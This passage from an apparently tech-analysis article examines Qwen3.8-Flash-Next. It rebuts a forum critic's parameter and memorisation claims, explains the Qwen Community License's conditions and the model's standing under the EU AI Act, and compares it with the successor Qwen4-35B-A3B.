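The harshest criticism came from a user called AdrienneNoctis, who wrote on Qwen's Hugging Face page that Flash-Next is a small model in disguise. AdrienneNoctis argued that it has only about 4 billion active parameters, that its experts are "crumbs", and that its benchmark scores come from a table of memorised phrases. The user concluded that a dense 7-billion-parameter model with the same table would be better.

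Commenters mostly mocked the style and accused the user of posting machine-written text. None checked the arithmetic, although a second user challenged them to.

The figure of 4 billion active parameters is too low, since the model's published dimensions give about 6.5 billion. The experts, Qwen Sparse Attention and the output vocabulary table add up to 3.8 billion, so the author may have overlooked Gated DeltaNet and the connections between layers. Besides the experts, the post mentions only "a thin attention stack", but Gated DeltaNet accounts for about a third of the active parameters.

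Each expert is small, as the post says, but each layer uses 11 at once, with a combined width of 11 × 640 = 7,040. That is 2.75 times the width of their input streams, an ordinary ratio for a dense model. The router chooses among 512 experts, so the model can use different weights for different tokens.

The claim about memorised phrases is also weak. Each row of the table depends on only two or three tokens, far too few to identify a benchmark question or store its answer. In Qwen's experiments on smaller models, the table added about three points to the average score, so most of the performance came from the rest of the model.

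AdrienneNoctis reports no test of the proposed 7B alternative. The 7B model would have to beat Flash-Next, which matches or outperforms the dense Qwen3.8-27B on most tests that include both, and a gain of a few points from the table would probably not be enough. AdrienneNoctis is right that Flash-Next needs a lot of storage for the amount of computation it does, which is a good reason for someone with a 32 GB graphics card and little main memory to choose the 27B model.

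### What the licence permits

Another discussion on Qwen's page is about why the model isn't under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and includes the full text of the Qwen Community License 1.0. Much of the wording resembles the short, permissive MIT licence. Anyone may use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sell, host or fine-tune the model free of charge, as long as they include the copyright and permission notices with every copy.

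Qwen adds two conditions for businesses:

- **Large products.** A company must prominently display the model's name in any commercial product or service that uses it and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.
- **Competing businesses.** A company needs a separate licence before any commercial use if it, or an affiliate, provides "Model as a Service" or sells an "AI Work Assistant".

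"Model as a Service" means letting other people use a language model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Merely passing requests on to models that someone else hosts doesn't count. An "AI Work Assistant" is an independent product designed mainly for coding or office work. Qwen excludes assistants for other fields, single-purpose tools such as translators, and AI features in products with a different main purpose.

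The second condition has no minimum size, so it applies to a two-person start-up as well as to Amazon. It also depends on what business the company is in, rather than on what it does with Flash-Next:

| Use | Separate licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Running the model at home | No |
| A law firm using it on its own documents | No |
| A company selling a translation tool built on it | No, unless it is also in one of the two businesses |
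| A start-up selling access to it through an API | Yes |
| A start-up selling a coding assistant built on it | Yes |
| A cloud company that hosts other models, using this one to answer customers' questions | Yes |

Companies in the two businesses may still use the model internally, but only if they don't make its outputs available to anyone else. Read literally, this could prevent a cloud company's programmers from using Flash-Next to write code that the company delivers to customers. The text doesn't include a price for the separate licence.

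DataNorth advises teams planning a hosted coding or office assistant to review the terms before deploying the model. That is sensible, and they should also check what their affiliates do.

### Publishing and using compressed versions

The licence covers the weights and explicitly allows modified copies, so volunteers may compress the model and publish the result. They have to include Qwen's notices, and the same conditions apply to people who download their files. qtum writes on the card for its files that the licence is "inherited" from the original and "is not MIT". Another volunteer, 0xKitkat, warned on a page prepared before the release that Qwen's terms would govern any GGUF files.

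Publishing a file is different from providing a model as a service, because the people who download it run it themselves. Most volunteers therefore need no separate licence. A company that also sells hosted models might need one, because publishing compressed files to promote that business could count as a commercial purpose. A general desktop chat program that runs models on the user's own computer probably falls outside both definitions, but one sold mainly for coding might not.

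### How the licence compares with Apache 2.0

Qwen used Apache 2.0 for Qwen3-Next, its previous architecture preview, as the page header above Gmc2's *Will there be dedicated technical report for Qwen3-Next?* shows. Apache 2.0 also requires people to keep certain notices, but has no conditions for large products or particular types of business. It explicitly licenses the contributors' relevant patents, which the Qwen Community License doesn't mention.

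Alibaba changed the licence for some models but kept Apache 2.0 for others. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes this split within the Qwen3.8 generation. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba did not release the weights of its next flagship.

| Model | Main parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|
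| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | Qwen3.8-Max licence |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Weights not published |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Apache 2.0 |

Alibaba seems to give away models small enough for ordinary hardware and restrict those other companies might host at a profit. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*, written shortly before Flash-Next came out, links such restrictions to the cost of computing and a price war among Chinese AI companies. It adds that smaller developers may not mind. The new terms change almost nothing for people who run Flash-Next at home.

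### The EU AI Act

Constantin argues that Flash-Next may not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for open-source models. Constantin points to Recital 103, an explanatory passage that excludes models the provider offers "against a price" or otherwise monetises.

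The argument is sound, but the wording of Article 53(2) is a stronger basis for it than the recital. The article covers only models whose free and open-source licence lets people obtain, use, change and share them, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Qwen's licence gives most people all of these rights, but a hosting company needs further permission to use the model commercially. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines specifically list requiring a separate commercial licence for certain uses as a disqualifying restriction. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how the Commission is likely to interpret the law.

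The requirement to display the model's name is less of a problem on its own, because Recital 102 allows licences that require credit for the original provider. Recital 103 is also harder to apply than Constantin suggests, because Qwen gives the weights away and, under the recital, publishing a model in an open repository is not in itself monetisation. It is debatable whether selling a hosted version or separate licences counts as monetisation.

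Legal writers have criticised the Act for being vague about open source. Kazeeva, of the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, objects that it doesn't precisely define the open-source systems exempted under Article 2(12). That exemption covers complete AI systems, and the separate one for general-purpose models, in Article 53(2), is more detailed.

The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Flash-Next is probably well below this limit. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, so a model with 6 billion active parameters would need about 280 trillion training tokens to reach the limit, several times what developers usually report.

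If Flash-Next doesn't qualify, Alibaba has to provide the two kinds of documentation. It also has to appoint a representative in the EU, because Article 54 exempts only open-source providers from that duty. These requirements don't prevent Alibaba from releasing the model, and they create no new duties for people who only run it at home. European companies that build products on the model might benefit, since they would be entitled to more information about it.

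Constantin also warns that companies building on Qwen inherit "whatever the licence eventually becomes". This overstates the risk for Flash-Next. Alibaba can choose different terms for future models, but nothing in version 1.0 of the licence lets it change the terms for copies people already have.

### Downloads

By September 5, ten days after the release, Hugging Face had recorded 351,374 downloads and 4,878 likes for the official model, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). That suggests considerable interest, but the download total doesn't show how many people ran the model, because Hugging Face generally counts requests for a small configuration file. One person or an automated system can add many downloads without fetching all 360 GB.

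The official figure also leaves out most home users, who download compressed versions from other pages. The popularity of those pages varies greatly. The page run by qtum, for example, showed only 702 downloads in a month.

### After three months

Developers were still improving the compressed versions in November, when Unsloth announced version 3.1 of its method. By then, most of the detailed reports about the model were setup guides and speed tests. They show that people had learned to run it well, but contain little evidence of whether anyone used it as their main model for everyday work.

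Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on November 16, could not replace Flash-Next on home computers because Alibaba didn't publish its weights. The first serious successor arrived on December 4. Qwen4-35B-A3B is close to what the disappointed commenters had asked for in August. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, gives most of its dimensions, and Qwen's own page lists the total:

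| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Main parameters | 125 billion | 35 billion |
| Active parameters | 6 billion | 3.8 billion |
| N-gram table | 51 billion | 20.5 billion |
| Total, with drafting module | 180 billion | 57 billion |
| Experts used per layer | 10 of 512, plus one shared | 8 of 256, plus one shared |
| Context without adjustment | 262,144 tokens | more than 1 million |

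The Chinese technology site 智东西 reports in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that the new model scores higher than Flash-Next on 6 of 12 benchmarks, including DeepSWE. It does so with less than a third of Flash-Next's main parameters, though Flash-Next matches or beats it on the other six.

智东西 also reports that the model scored 25 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, five points above Qwen3.8-27B and the highest of any model under 150 billion parameters. It doesn't necessarily outscore Flash-Next, which may exceed that limit because it has 125 billion parameters without its n-gram table but 176 billion with it.

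The article's headline gives the memory requirement as 18 GB. That is enough to hold the 35 billion main parameters at about four bits each if the table stays on an SSD, so the model should fit on a 24 GB graphics card. It should also generate text faster than Flash-Next on the same hardware because it uses fewer parameters per token. TechNode also reports that users can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off.

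For people with up to 64 GB of memory, Qwen4-35B-A3B is now probably the better model to try first. It needs far less compression to fit, and its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't have Flash-Next's restrictions on hosting and coding assistants. Owners of 128 GB machines have less reason to switch now, because they can run a good four-bit version of Flash-Next and the benchmarks are evenly divided between the two models. That may soon change, since the Qwen team has promised more open Qwen4 models.
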